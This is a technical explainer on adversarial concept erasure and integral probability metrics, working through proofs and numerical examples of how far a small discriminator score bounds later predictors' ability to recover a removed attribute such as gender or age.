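# Adversarial concept erasure and integral probability metrics: what the bounds guarantee about recovering a removed concept

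## What adversarial erasure is and what a guarantee would have to say

Adversarial concept erasure is a machine-learning technique for removing one chosen piece of information, such as a person's gender, from the numerical description that a model computes of its input. Two models train against each other. One produces the description, and the other uses it to guess which group the input belongs to. Training continues until the guesses are little better than chance. The technique comes from work on fairness, privacy and transfer between datasets, and is usually meant to let an organisation share useful data without a sensitive attribute.

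Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, trained a network whose internal features would not reveal which of two datasets an example came from, so that a classifier trained on one dataset would also work on the other. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, applied the idea to a sensitive attribute, such as gender or race, instead of the dataset. Both papers were published in final form in 2016.

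Theorems from fair representation learning show that the guessing model's failure gives a limited guarantee about other models. When the guessing model's score is an integral probability metric, which is a kind of distance between two distributions, a small score caps what a stated class of later models can do with the description. The cap applies only to models that receive the description in its finished form, and only to the population on which the score was measured.

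### The data owner and the vendor

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) describes the problem as a transaction. A data owner holds records about people and sells a version of them to a vendor. The vendor trains models on that data and sells the predictions, for instance to an advertiser looking for people likely to be interested in a product. The owner would like those predictions not to depend on gender, but does not know what the vendor will predict and cannot control the vendor's models, so the owner can only choose the form of the data.

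Deleting the gender column is not enough, because a model can infer gender from other columns that correlate with it. The owner instead uses an *encoder* to turn each record X into a vector Z, its *representation*, and gives the vendor only the vectors. Gender here is the *concept* S that the owner wants to remove. A *predictor* is any model the vendor later trains with Z as input, whatever it predicts. The owner also trains a *discriminator*, a function that distinguishes women's representations from men's, and uses it only while building the encoder.

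Madras and colleagues tested the arrangement on insurance claims and physician records for more than 60,000 patients. The concept to be erased was whether a patient's age was above or below 70. They trained the encoder, froze it and then, in the vendor's role, trained new predictors of whether a patient had filed a claim for each of ten medical conditions in a given year. They had used none of those ten labels to train the encoder.

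An *indifferent* vendor wants accurate predictions and does not care about gender, so its predictor will use traces of gender where they help. An *adversarial* vendor wants to discriminate and will predict gender directly if the representation allows it. The usual measure of harm is the *prediction gap*, the difference in a predictor's average output between the two groups. If both vendors choose from the same set of predictors, the indifferent one cannot produce a larger gap than the adversarial one, who is looking for the largest, so any limit on the adversarial vendor's gap also applies to the indifferent vendor's. Before the release, the owner uses the discriminator as a stand-in for the adversarial vendor, and Madras and colleagues point out that a weak discriminator leads the owner to underestimate the danger.

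The adversarial vendor can be a participant in the data sharing. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a medical institution that shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can train detectors for a collapsed lung. The concept to hide is the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past invasive treatment. A participating hospital knows from its clinical records which of its own patients had a tube. It can use those cases as labels to train a model that infers whether other institutions' patients had one, without access to the erasure method.

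### The training game

The owner trains encoder and discriminator in alternation:

1. The encoder computes representations for a batch of records, and the discriminator assigns each one to a group.
2. With the encoder held fixed, a gradient step changes the discriminator so that it separates the groups better.
3. With the discriminator held fixed, a gradient step changes the encoder so that the discriminator separates them worse.
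4. After many rounds the owner freezes the encoder and discards the discriminator.

Left at that, the game has a useless solution. An encoder that maps every record to the same vector defeats every discriminator, and the vendor learns nothing about anybody. The loss that the encoder minimises therefore has further terms. In the version of Madras and colleagues it is

α · (task loss) + β · (reconstruction loss) + γ · (discriminator's score),

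where the three weights set the balance between usefulness and erasure. The task loss measures how badly a classifier predicts some label of interest from Z. The reconstruction loss measures how badly a second network, the decoder, rebuilds the original record. The decoder receives S alongside Z, so good reconstruction does not require Z itself to carry the concept.

An owner who knows the vendor's task can rely on the task loss, but an owner who doesn't needs the reconstruction term, because training would otherwise remove everything irrelevant to the one label the owner had thought of. For the ten medical conditions, Madras and colleagues gave reconstruction full weight and the task loss none, which worked better in practice.

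Alternating between encoder and discriminator updates is a heuristic with no proof of convergence, as Edwards and Storkey say of their own version. The encoder gets weak gradients if the discriminator is too good and uninformative ones if it is too poor. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric*, note that finding the best discriminator at every update would take too long, so practitioners improve it for only a few steps, perhaps five. The score at the end of training therefore comes from the discriminator those steps reached, and a better one may exist.

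*TEA* (2026) applies the same game to the text encoder of an image generator. One group consists of prompts containing an unwanted concept, and the other of "anchor" prompts that stand in for prompts without it. *TEA* proves that, if the encoder and discriminator have enough capacity, the game has an equilibrium at which the two groups' representations have exactly the same distribution. A real training run may not reach that equilibrium.

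### Scoring the discriminator with an integral probability metric

How much we can conclude from a low score depends on how we compute it. Ganin and colleagues and Edwards and Storkey used cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers. Madras and colleagues replaced it with a simpler quantity, the discriminator's average output on one group minus its average on the other. They did so partly because cross-entropy can train the discriminator poorly when one group is much larger than the other.

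The largest such difference over a whole set of functions is an *integral probability metric*, or IPM, the name under which Müller (1997) studied these distances. Let V be the *discriminator class*, meaning the set of all functions allowed in the discriminator's role. Then

IPM(V) = sup over v in V of | E[v(Z) | S = 0] − E[v(Z) | S = 1] |.

E[v(Z) | S = 0] is the average of v over the representations of group 0, and "sup" is the supremum, which is the largest value or, if there is no largest, the limit that the values approach. A vendor's prediction gap is a difference of the same form, so Madras and colleagues could prove that the score of an optimal discriminator bounds the gap of every later yes-or-no predictor.

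Different choices of V give different metrics, several of which have names of their own.

*Total variation distance* results when V contains all functions with values between 0 and 1. It is the strictest of the common choices and never exceeds 1. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) instead uses functions with values between −1 and 1, which doubles the distance.

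The *Wasserstein distance* results when V consists of all 1-Lipschitz functions, those whose outputs at any two inputs differ by at most the distance between the inputs. It also equals the least total work needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability, where the work of each move is the amount moved times the distance.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) uses a kernel k(x, y), a function that measures the similarity of two points. A common one is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − y)²/2) for numbers on a line, which is 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Each kernel has a space of functions built from weighted sums of these similarities. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) defines MMD by setting V to the unit ball of that space, which contains the functions whose norm is at most 1. For the Gaussian kernel, all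 the functions in V are very smooth.

A small case can be worked by hand. Suppose that Z is a single number, 0, 1 or 2. Among women (S = 0) the three values have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and among men (S = 1) they have 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. For any function v, the difference between the group averages is

(0.5 − 0.2) · v(0) + (0.3 − 0.3) · v(1) + (0.2 − 0.5) · v(2) = 0.3 · (v(0) − v(2)).

Every IPM between these two distributions is therefore 0.3 times the largest difference between v(0) and v(2) over functions v in the class. For functions into [0, 1], the largest difference is 1, so the total variation distance is 0.3. For 1-Lipschitz functions it is 2, because the points are 2 apart, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.6. For the unit ball of a kernel space it is √(k(0, 0) + k(2, 2) − 2k(0, 2)). With the Gaussian kernel, this is √(2 − 2e⁻²), or about 1.315, so the MMD is about 0.39.

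If the encoder now divides all its outputs by 100, Z takes the values 0, 0.01 and 0.02 with the same probabilities as before.

| Discriminator class V | Metric | Z = 0, 1, 2 | Z = 0, 0.01, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All functions into [0, 1] | Total variation | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1-Lipschitz functions | Wasserstein | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| Unit ball, Gaussian kernel | MMD | 0.39 | 0.006 |

Two of the scores are now close to zero, but a vendor can guess gender exactly as well as before. The rule "woman if Z = 0, otherwise man" is right for 50% of women and 80% of men in both cases. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the two, is 65%, compared with 50% for blind guessing. The value 0.006 is still a valid bound for a vendor who uses only 1-Lipschitz predictors, but it does not apply to one who multiplies Z by 100 first.

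An owner has only a finite sample, however, and total variation can be hard to estimate from one. When representations are continuous vectors, two samples will almost never share a point, so some function equals 1 on every woman in the sample and 0 on every man. The measured distance is then 1 even if the true distributions are identical. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that the sample estimate of total variation need not approach the true value as data accumulate, while their estimates of the Wasserstein distance and MMD do. MMD is the easiest of the three to compute. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the standard estimate of its square, which is the sum of the average similarities within each group minus twice the average similarity between the groups.

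*ReLU integral probability metric and its applications* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the general trade-off in choosing V. Enlarging V can only raise the IPM. A larger class detects more complicated differences between the groups, but it overfits more easily and is harder to optimise over. Much of the research on IPMs for fairness looks for a small V that still controls a large set of predictors.

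### What a guarantee has to fix

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, define the guarantee an owner would ideally want to give. They call an encoder ε-fair if the prediction gap is at most ε for every later predictor and every task. A training procedure has a guarantee at confidence 1 − δ if it returns an ε-fair encoder with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the owner could tell a regulator that the procedure has at most a 5% chance of producing an encoder on which some vendor could build a predictor with a gap above ten percentage points.

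Most results guarantee less. Readers can compare them by the predictors and population they cover, the access the recipient has, and what counts as recovering the concept.

A guarantee has to specify the class of predictors, V, first because the owner must choose it before the vendor chooses anything. Kim and colleagues show that if the IPM is below ε, the prediction gap is also below ε for any predictor whose output, after any transformation the fairness measure applies, gives a function in V. Other predictors require a further argument. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) ends by warning that a strong adversary may still find what a weak one missed.

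In the patient records used by Madras and colleagues, a large drop in MMD between the age groups did not make age group harder to recover. An encoder trained without any fairness measure gave an MMD of 0.011, and a separate neural network recovered the age group from its representations with 78.7% accuracy. A variant whose discriminator saw only the classifier's outputs and the true labels reduced the MMD more than 300-fold, to 0.000034, but the network's accuracy was still 78.7%. Only the full method, whose discriminator worked on the representation itself, lowered the accuracy, to 76.1%. Always guessing the larger group would have scored about 74%.

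The population matters because an IPM compares two distributions, and distributions change. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, give the example of a disease that becomes more common in one group after doctors update the diagnostic criteria. The encoder stays the same, but the mix of sick and healthy people in that group changes, so representations that matched before can no longer match. Even without such a shift, the owner measures a sample, while the vendor works with new people. Luo and colleagues object to earlier bounds because owners estimate them on training and validation data, and overfitting can make the estimate too low.

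Madras and colleagues assume a frozen encoder, so the vendor can do anything with the vectors it receives except change how they are produced. Someone who downloads a language model also has the encoder and can train its weights further, and no inequality about a fixed Z covers that case. This gap matters most when the target is hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that would help someone cause serious harm. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports, citing earlier work, that targeted retraining can often restore such knowledge after it has been erased.

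Finally, a guarantee depends on how recovery is defined. Two possible measures are the prediction gap and balanced accuracy, which are closely related when there are two groups. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports leakage as twice the balanced accuracy minus one. For the 65% rule above, this gives 0.3, which is the total variation distance. A different standard is *guardedness*, which holds when no predictor of a stated kind does better than a constant guess at the concept. He et al. use the linear version, which holds exactly when the two groups have the same average representation, but nonlinear predictors may still recover the concept.

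Whether a language model counts as having lost a piece of knowledge can depend on the standard used. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) tested models after attempts to remove particular knowledge from them. It trained a small decoder on each layer's hidden states and checked it on held-out questions. A model could fail every multiple-choice question on the subject while the decoder still recovered the answers from the model's hidden states.

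## How a discriminator's score limits later predictors

A predictor that treats women and men differently could itself serve as a discriminator, because its outputs help tell the two groups apart. Madras and colleagues used this to prove a bound for yes-or-no predictors, and Kim and colleagues gave a version for any IPM.

### The proof for yes-or-no predictors

Let g be the vendor's predictor, with output 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let h be the discriminator, whose output is its guess at the group, 0 or 1. Write E₀ and E₁ for averages over the representations of group 0 and group 1. The prediction gap of g is

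gap(g) = | E₀[g] − E₁[g] |,

and Madras and colleagues score the discriminator by

score(h) = E₀[1 − h] + E₁[h] − 1.

The first and second terms are the shares of group 0 and group 1, respectively, that h classifies correctly. A discriminator that is always right scores 1, and one that gives everybody the same answer scores 0. By the theorem, if a discriminator h* has the highest possible score, then score(h*) ≥ gap(g) for every yes-or-no predictor g.

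1. Suppose g answers yes at least as often in group 0 as in group 1. Then gap(g) = E₀[g] − E₁[g]. Since E₁[g] = 1 − E₁[1 − g], this equals E₀[g] + E₁[1 − g] − 1.
2. Take the discriminator that guesses the opposite of g, so h = 1 − g. Its score is E₀[g] + E₁[1 − g] − 1, which is exactly gap(g).
3. If g answers yes more often in group 1, take h = g instead. Its score is E₁[g] − E₀[g], again exactly gap(g).
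4. The best discriminator scores at least as high as either of these, so score(h*) ≥ gap(g).

In the earlier example, Z was 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 among women (group 0) and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 among men (group 1). Suppose a vendor's model selects everyone with Z = 0 or Z = 1 to see an advertisement. It selects 80% of women and 50% of men, a gap of 0.3. A discriminator that guesses "woman" for the people selected and "man" for the rest correctly classifies 80% of women and 50% of men, so it scores 0.8 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.3.

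The score simplifies to E₁[h] − E₀[h], so the best discriminator sets h to 1 wherever Z is more likely among men and to 0 wherever it is more likely among women. Where Z is equally likely in both groups, the choice of h doesn't affect the score. In the example the best score is also 0.3, so no yes-or-no predictor can have a gap above 30 percentage points. Z has three values, so there are only eight such predictors. Four have a gap of 30 percentage points and four have no gap.

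In steps 2 and 3 the discriminator needs only the output of g, not Z. Madras and colleagues conclude that if the owner gives the discriminator only the outputs of the owner's own classifier, the best possible score is that classifier's gap. Training then amounts to adding the gap to the loss as a penalty, and the score doesn't limit any other predictor. A discriminator that receives Z can find differences that the classifier ignores, so its score limits other predictors too. This fits the result on the patient records, where the discriminator that received only outputs and labels left age group as easy to recover as before.

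Gradient-based training requires outputs that vary smoothly, so in practice g and h return numbers between 0 and 1. Madras and colleagues treat each number as the probability of answering yes. The proof still holds because 1 − g also lies between 0 and 1 and the averages obey the same equations.

### The general version and the choice of φ

Many predictors return a score on some scale, such as a credit rating, and a separate rule turns the score into a decision. Kim and colleagues therefore add a function φ, which converts the predictor's output into the quantity whose average the owner wants to compare. For a predictor f, the gap becomes

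gap_φ(f) = | E₀[φ(f(Z))] − E₁[φ(f(Z))] |.

The function φ∘f applies f first and then φ. If the IPM over V is below ε and φ∘f belongs to V, then gap_φ(f) is also below ε. This follows because the IPM is the largest difference in averages over all functions in V, and φ∘f is one of those functions.

The bound depends on the condition that φ∘f belongs to V. The theorem of Madras and colleagues is the case in which V contains every function with values 0 and 1, so every yes-or-no predictor meets the condition. The absolute value in the IPM's definition accounts for the option of reversing a predictor's guesses. Without it, V must contain the opposite of each of its functions. In the example, the rule "man if Z = 0, otherwise woman" scores 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, but reversing the rule gives a score of 0.3.

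Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove a related result for any V that contains the negative of each of its functions. For such a V, the IPM equals minus the lowest average loss that a classifier from V can reach, for a loss that divides each example's contribution by its group's share of the population. This division cancels the group sizes, so an IPM of 0.1 means the same thing whether women make up half of the records or a tenth.

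Kim and colleagues discuss three choices of φ. The identity, φ(w) = w, compares the groups' average outputs. The threshold function, which is 1 when w ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, compares how often each group gets a positive prediction. The hinge, φ(w) = max(w + 1, 0), is a common substitute for the threshold function, whose gradient is zero on both sides of its jump and so can't guide training.

The choice can determine whether a bound applies. For example, in the shrunken representation described earlier, Z is 0, 0.01 or 0.02, and the Wasserstein distance between the groups is 0.006. The predictor f(z) = z − 0.005 is 1-Lipschitz.

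| φ | Average for women | Average for men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Hinge | 1.002 | 1.008 | 0.006 |
| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The identity and the hinge do not increase distances, so φ∘f is still 1-Lipschitz and the Wasserstein bound of 0.006 holds. The threshold turns a tiny change in f into a jump from 0 to 1, so the combined function is no longer in V. A vendor who advertises to everyone with a non-negative score would reach 50% of women and 80% of men, a gap of 0.3, which is fifty times the bound.

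Two groups can have the same average output and still receive different decisions. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) notes that equal averages leave the rest of the prediction distribution unconstrained. Suppose a lender's model gives every woman a score of 0.5, half of the men 0.2 and the other half 0.8. Both groups average 0.5, but if the lender approves only scores above 0.6, it approves half of the men and no women.

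For scores between 0 and 1, limiting the gap at every threshold also limits the gap in average scores. *Retiring ΔDP* (2023) proves that the gap in average scores is at most the average of the threshold gaps, taken over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A bound on total variation limits the gap at every threshold because its V contains every thresholded predictor.

### From a gap to recovery of the concept

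The same bound applies to a predictor of gender itself. If h guesses the group, its balanced accuracy is

½ · (E₀[1 − h] + E₁[h]) = ½ + ½ · score(h).

The score of h is at most its prediction gap. If no yes-or-no predictor has a gap above ε = 0.1, no classifier can predict gender with balanced accuracy above 55%.

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) states the same relation for the best classifier, whose balanced accuracy is ½ plus half the total variation distance. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) uses the balanced error rate, which is one minus balanced accuracy. When the distance is zero, the lowest possible balanced error rate is ½, the same as random guessing.

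Luo and colleagues express the gap through covariance, a measure of how far two variables move together. For a yes-or-no prediction and a two-valued concept,

gap = | Cov(prediction, S) | / Var(S).

Let p be the share of people in group 1. The covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the groups' average predictions, and the variance of S is p(1 − p), so dividing the covariance by the variance gives that difference. The predictor with the largest gap between groups is therefore also the one whose covariance with S is largest in absolute value. Luo and colleagues use this to justify estimating the worst gap by training a model to predict S.

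Balanced accuracy can differ considerably from ordinary accuracy, the share of all guesses that are right. In the patient records used by Madras and colleagues, about 74% of people were in the larger age group. With a gap of 0.1, a classifier could be right about everyone in the larger group and 10% of the smaller one. Its ordinary accuracy would be 76.6%, but its balanced accuracy would be only 55%.

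The same arithmetic also gives a minimum gap from an observed accuracy. If the larger group has share q, an ordinary accuracy of A requires a gap of at least (A − q)/(1 − q). The network that recovered age group with 78.7% accuracy from the unprotected representations must have had a gap of at least about 0.18. After the full method reduced its accuracy to 76.1%, the gap was still at least about 0.08. Any valid upper bound on the gap for all predictors using that encoder must therefore be at least about 0.08, even though the MMD between the age groups was only 0.000027.

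A cap on balanced accuracy also limits only average accuracy, so Z can still reveal the concept with certainty for a few people. Suppose Z takes one value for 10% of women and no men, and a second value for everyone else. The total variation distance is 0.1 and the cap is 55%, but anyone who sees the first value knows for certain that the person is a woman.

The 55% figure also applies only if V contains the classifier that makes the guess. A classifier that outputs 0 or 1 jumps between the two values, as the threshold function does, so small Wasserstein and MMD scores do not cap its accuracy in this way. In the shrunken example, the Wasserstein distance would give a cap of 50.3%, but a simple rule reaches 65%.

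### Comparing people with the same true label

Equal rates of positive predictions are not always desirable. If a disease is more common among people over 70, a perfectly accurate predictor has a prediction gap between the age groups, and a small enough bound on that gap rules out that predictor. *Equalized odds* instead requires equal error rates. The predictor should give false alarms equally often among healthy people in both groups, and miss the disease equally often among sick people in both groups.

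Let Y be the true label, 1 for sick and 0 for healthy. The equalized-odds gap is the difference between the groups' false-alarm rates plus the difference between their miss rates. To bound it, Madras and colleagues give the discriminator the label Y as well as Z, and add up its scores on the healthy and on the sick:

score_EO(h) = Σ over y = 0, 1 of ( E[1 − h | S = 0, Y = y] + E[h | S = 1, Y = y] − 1 ).

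Creager (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, writes this equivalently as two minus the sum of the discriminator's average errors on the four combinations of group and label.

The proof applies the earlier argument twice. Among healthy people, the discriminator outputs either g's prediction or its opposite, whichever scores higher, and its score equals the difference in false-alarm rates. It does the same among sick people, where its score equals the difference in miss rates. The two scores add up to g's equalized-odds gap, so the best discriminator scores at least that much.

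The discriminator needs Y because the better choice can differ between the two labels. Suppose that half of each group is sick and a model gives these rates of positive diagnosis:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 30% | 10% |
| Sick | 60% | 80% |
| Everyone | 45% | 45% |

The ordinary prediction gap is zero, but the equalized-odds gap is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Among healthy people, a positive diagnosis makes the patient more likely to be a woman, and among sick people, more likely to be a man. A discriminator given only the diagnosis cannot use it to predict the patient's sex, while one also given Y scores 0.4.

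Kim and colleagues extend this to IPMs by adding two of them, one between the groups' healthy members and one between their sick members. *Equal opportunity*, a weaker standard, requires equal error rates for only one label, so one IPM is enough.

Conditioning on a label limits the guarantee to that label, which the owner must have during erasure. Madras and colleagues trained the discriminator with an index of the patient's risk of death as the label, then measured equalized-odds gaps for ten medical conditions that were not used as labels in that training. The gaps were about 20% smaller on average than those of models trained directly on the original data, and their method gave the smallest gap of the five methods compared for seven of the ten conditions. For one condition, the gap fell from 0.419 to 0.199. These results are encouraging, but the theorem does not predict them because it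 bounds error rates only for the label used to train the discriminator.

### Concepts such as age and income

Splitting age at 70 treats a person of 69 and a person of 20 as members of the same group. With exact ages there are no longer two groups to compare. Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, instead compare the representations of people at each age with those of the whole population. Their measure is the expectation of IPMs, or EIPM:

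EIPM(V) = average over s of IPM between P(Z | S = s) and P(Z).

Here P(Z | S = s) is the distribution of representations among people with concept value s, and P(Z) is the distribution among everyone. The average gives each s the weight it has in the population. The matching gap for a predictor f is

average over s of | E[f(Z) | S = s] − E[f(Z)] |,

the typical distance between the average prediction at one age and the average prediction overall. If f belongs to V, this gap is at most the EIPM. At each age the difference in averages is at most that age's IPM, and averaging both sides over ages preserves the inequality. For predictors outside V, Kong and colleagues add a term for how badly V approximates them.

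The EIPM is on a different scale from the two-group IPM. When the two groups are the same size, the whole population is an even mixture of them, so each group is half as far from the population as from the other group. In the running example, the total variation distance between the groups is 0.3, so the EIPM is 0.15. If one group has only a tenth of the people, the EIPM falls to 0.054, although the groups are as easy to tell apart as before.

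Averaging over s can also hide large gaps at particular ages. The EIPM can be 0.01 even if the gap is 1 for 1% of the population and 0 for the rest. But at that EIPM, for any one predictor in V, at most 10% of people have an age at which the gap is 0.1 or more, since otherwise the average would exceed 0.01.

A dataset may contain only one person with a given exact age or income, which is too few to estimate a distribution. Kong and colleagues therefore also count people with nearby values of S, giving less weight to those further away. They choose MMD as the IPM because it has a formula, whereas the Wasserstein distance would require a search for the best discriminator for every person in the data. They also give a version that compares only people with the true label Y = 1, which extends equal opportunity to continuous concepts.

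Their theorem uses the identity for φ, so it compares average predictions. For yes-or-no predictions, the average determines the whole distribution, so equal averages at every age mean the prediction is independent of age. *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (2022) warns that this does not hold for predictions in general. An insurer could charge every 30-year-old 500 euros, half of all 70-year-olds 200 euros and the other half 800. The average premium is the same at both ages, but the distribution of premiums still depends on age.

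### What the proofs assume

The proof of the basic bound does not use the vendor's task, so the bound holds even for a prediction that nobody had thought of when the owner released the data. It also does not depend on how the vendor trains the predictor or how much data the vendor has. Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, see a legal use for this. A contract between an organisation that holds data and one that processes it cannot list every future use, but a bound over all yes-or-no functions of Z covers the uses that the contract omits.

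The limit holds only if the encoder stays frozen and the predictor receives nothing about a person except Z. Suppose the encoder flips a coin for each person and outputs the true gender on heads and the opposite gender on tails. The representation is then independent of gender, and every IPM is zero, but a vendor who also obtains the coin results can recover everyone's gender.

The proofs also use population averages rather than sample averages, and the best discriminator in V rather than the one found in training. A trained discriminator can score much lower than the best one. In the three-value example, a discriminator that guesses "man" only when Z = 1 scores zero, because that value is equally common in both groups. An owner who relied on that score would report perfect erasure, although a vendor could still guess gender with 65% balanced accuracy.

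## Predictors that the discriminator class does not contain

A small IPM limits the prediction gap of a predictor f only if φ∘f belongs to the discriminator class V. A vendor can choose a predictor for which φ∘f is outside V, either because the functions in V are not steep enough or because they are too simple. The gap can then be as large as 1, the maximum for outputs between 0 and 1, in which case the predictor recovers the concept every time.

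### A threshold between two nearby points

Suppose an encoder gives every woman Z = 0 and every man Z = 0.01. A 1-Lipschitz function can differ by at most 0.01 between these two points, and v(z) = z reaches that difference, so the Wasserstein distance between the groups is 0.01. But the rule "man if Z is above 0.005" classifies everyone correctly, so its gap is 1, a hundred times the Wasserstein distance.

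The rule lies outside V because its output jumps, but a continuous function such as f(z) = 100z can also lie outside V and have a gap of 1. A function whose slope never exceeds L is L times a 1-Lipschitz function, so its gap is at most L times the Wasserstein distance. For L = 100 that limit is 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any gap up to 1. A neural network can reach a slope of 100 with two layers that each multiply their input by ten.

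A Wasserstein bound can still help with a thresholded score if few people score close to the cut-off. Let f be 1-Lipschitz, and let the vendor accept everyone with f(Z) ≥ t. Replace the jump at t by a ramp of width w. The ramp's slope is 1/w, so its gap is at most W/w, where W is the Wasserstein distance. The ramp and the jump differ only for people who score within w of the cut-off. The gap of the accept-or-reject decision is therefore at most

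W/w + (share of people who score within w of t),

taking the share from whichever group has more such people. With W = 0.006, w = 0.1 and 5% of people in the band, the limit is 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11. In the two-point example everybody is 0.005 from the cut-off, and no choice of w brings the limit below 1. The owner cannot check the share in advance, because it depends on a score that the vendor has not built yet.

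### The parity of 101 signs

In the second example, the discriminators can be arbitrarily steep, but each one can only compare a weighted sum with a threshold. Let Z be a string of 101 signs, each +1 or −1, with all 2¹⁰¹ strings equally likely. The concept S is the string's *parity*, which is 0 if the number of minus signs is even and 1 if it is odd. Each group contains 2¹⁰⁰ strings. Multiplying the 101 signs gives +1 for group 0 and −1 for group 1, so a predictor that computes the product is always right.

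A linear threshold outputs 1 when w₁z₁ + … + w₁₀₁z₁₀₁ ≥ t and 0 otherwise. Write C(100, 50) for the number of ways to choose 50 items out of 100. The largest gap of any linear threshold is

C(100, 50) / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.08,

which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 54%. The proof pairs strings that differ in one sign.

1. Let g be a linear threshold. We can assume that its weights are not negative. If one is, reverse that sign in every string and make the weight positive. This only swaps the two groups, so the gap stays the same.
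2. Pick a position i and pair each string with the one that differs from it only there. This gives 2¹⁰⁰ pairs, each with one string from each group. A pair on which g gives the same answer twice contributes nothing to the difference between the groups. Any other pair contributes +1 or −1. If Nᵢ is the number of pairs on which g changes its answer, the gap is at most Nᵢ/2¹⁰⁰.
3. Since weight i is not negative, g can change only from 0 to 1 when sign i goes from −1 to +1. Nᵢ therefore equals the sum of zᵢ over all strings that g accepts, because pairs with both strings accepted cancel.
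4. Add this up over all positions. The total N₁ + … + N₁₀₁ is the sum of z₁ + … + z₁₀₁ over all accepted strings. It is largest when g accepts exactly the strings with more plus signs than minus signs, which is the majority rule.
5. Under the majority rule, one sign matters only when the other 100 split evenly, so every Nᵢ is C(100, 50) and the total is 101 · C(100, 50). For any g, then, at least one Nᵢ is no larger than C(100, 50), and step 2 gives the result.

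The majority rule attains this maximum. Whenever one sign decides the majority, the accepted string has exactly 50 minus signs, so it belongs to group 0. All the contributions in step 2 therefore have the same direction and add up.

Linear thresholds do even worse on longer strings. With 10,001 signs, their best gap is about 0.008, while the product of the signs still gives the parity exactly. The two groups have the same average representation, so the encoder passes the test for linear guardedness that He and colleagues use.

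A small neural network can compute the parity with one hidden layer of 101 *ReLU* units, each of which outputs max(x, 0), where x is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The network's output alternates between 0 and 1 each time the number of plus signs increases by one. Training might not find these weights, but a vendor who suspects a parity can compute the product directly.

### Extending a bound by approximation

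An owner could respond by choosing a very large V, but this would make optimisation harder and overfitting more likely, as described earlier. Kim and colleagues instead look for a small class of functions whose sums approximate many other functions.

Suppose that a weighted sum a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ of functions in V, plus a constant, stays within δ of the predictor f everywhere. Let M be the total weight |a₁| + … + |aₙ|. Then

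gap(f) ≤ M · IPM(V) + 2δ.

Each vᵢ has a gap of at most IPM(V), so the weighted sum has a gap of at most M · IPM(V). Replacing the sum with f changes each group's average by at most δ, which adds at most 2δ to the gap.

A closer approximation of f lowers δ but usually requires a larger total weight M. Steep or rapidly varying functions require the most weight. For example, under the Wasserstein distance, the function f(z) = 100z allows δ = 0, but M is then 100.

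### The sigmoid IPM

Kim and colleagues define V as the set of functions σ(θ · z + μ), where θ is any vector, μ is any number, and σ is the *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Their discriminator is therefore a single unit rather than the network that Madras and colleagues used.

θ can be arbitrarily long, so a sigmoid can come as close as we like to a linear threshold. Conversely, every sigmoid is a weighted average of linear thresholds. The sigmoid IPM therefore equals the largest gap of any linear threshold. This gap is 1 for the two nearby points, where the Wasserstein distance was 0.01, and about 0.08 for the parity of 101 signs.

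The table gives the guarantees when the sigmoid IPM is ε. The constant c depends on the class of predictors and on φ but not on ε, and may differ from row to row.

| Predictor f | φ | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Threshold | ε |
| Bounded Fourier norm | Polynomial | c · ε^(1/3) |
| Very smooth, including Gaussian-kernel machines | Polynomial | c · ε |
| Any predictor, if ε = 0 | Any | 0 |

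The bound from Kim and colleagues in the first row has an unspecified constant in front of ε, but the argument above shows that a constant of 1 is enough. So if the sigmoid IPM is 0.1, no linear classifier can predict the concept with balanced accuracy above 55%.

The last row holds because a sigmoid IPM of zero implies that the two groups have identical distributions. If every linear threshold has a gap of zero, every weighted sum of the coordinates of Z has the same distribution in both groups. The Cramér–Wold theorem then implies that Z also has the same distribution in both groups. Training never reaches exactly zero, though, and when the IPM is small but positive, the guarantee depends on the predictor.

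**Bounded Fourier norm.** One can write many functions as a sum of waves. The condition in the second row caps two quantities: the sum of the waves' amplitudes, and the sum of each amplitude times its frequency. By a theorem from 1995 that Kim and colleagues use, n sigmoids can imitate such a function with an error of order 1/√n. Each sigmoid's weight is at most some constant B, so the total weight is at most nB and

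gap ≤ nB · ε + 2C′/√n,

where C′ is another constant. The first term grows with n and the second shrinks. Choosing n near ε^(−2/3) makes both proportional to ε^(1/3). To halve this limit, the owner has to reduce the IPM to an eighth.

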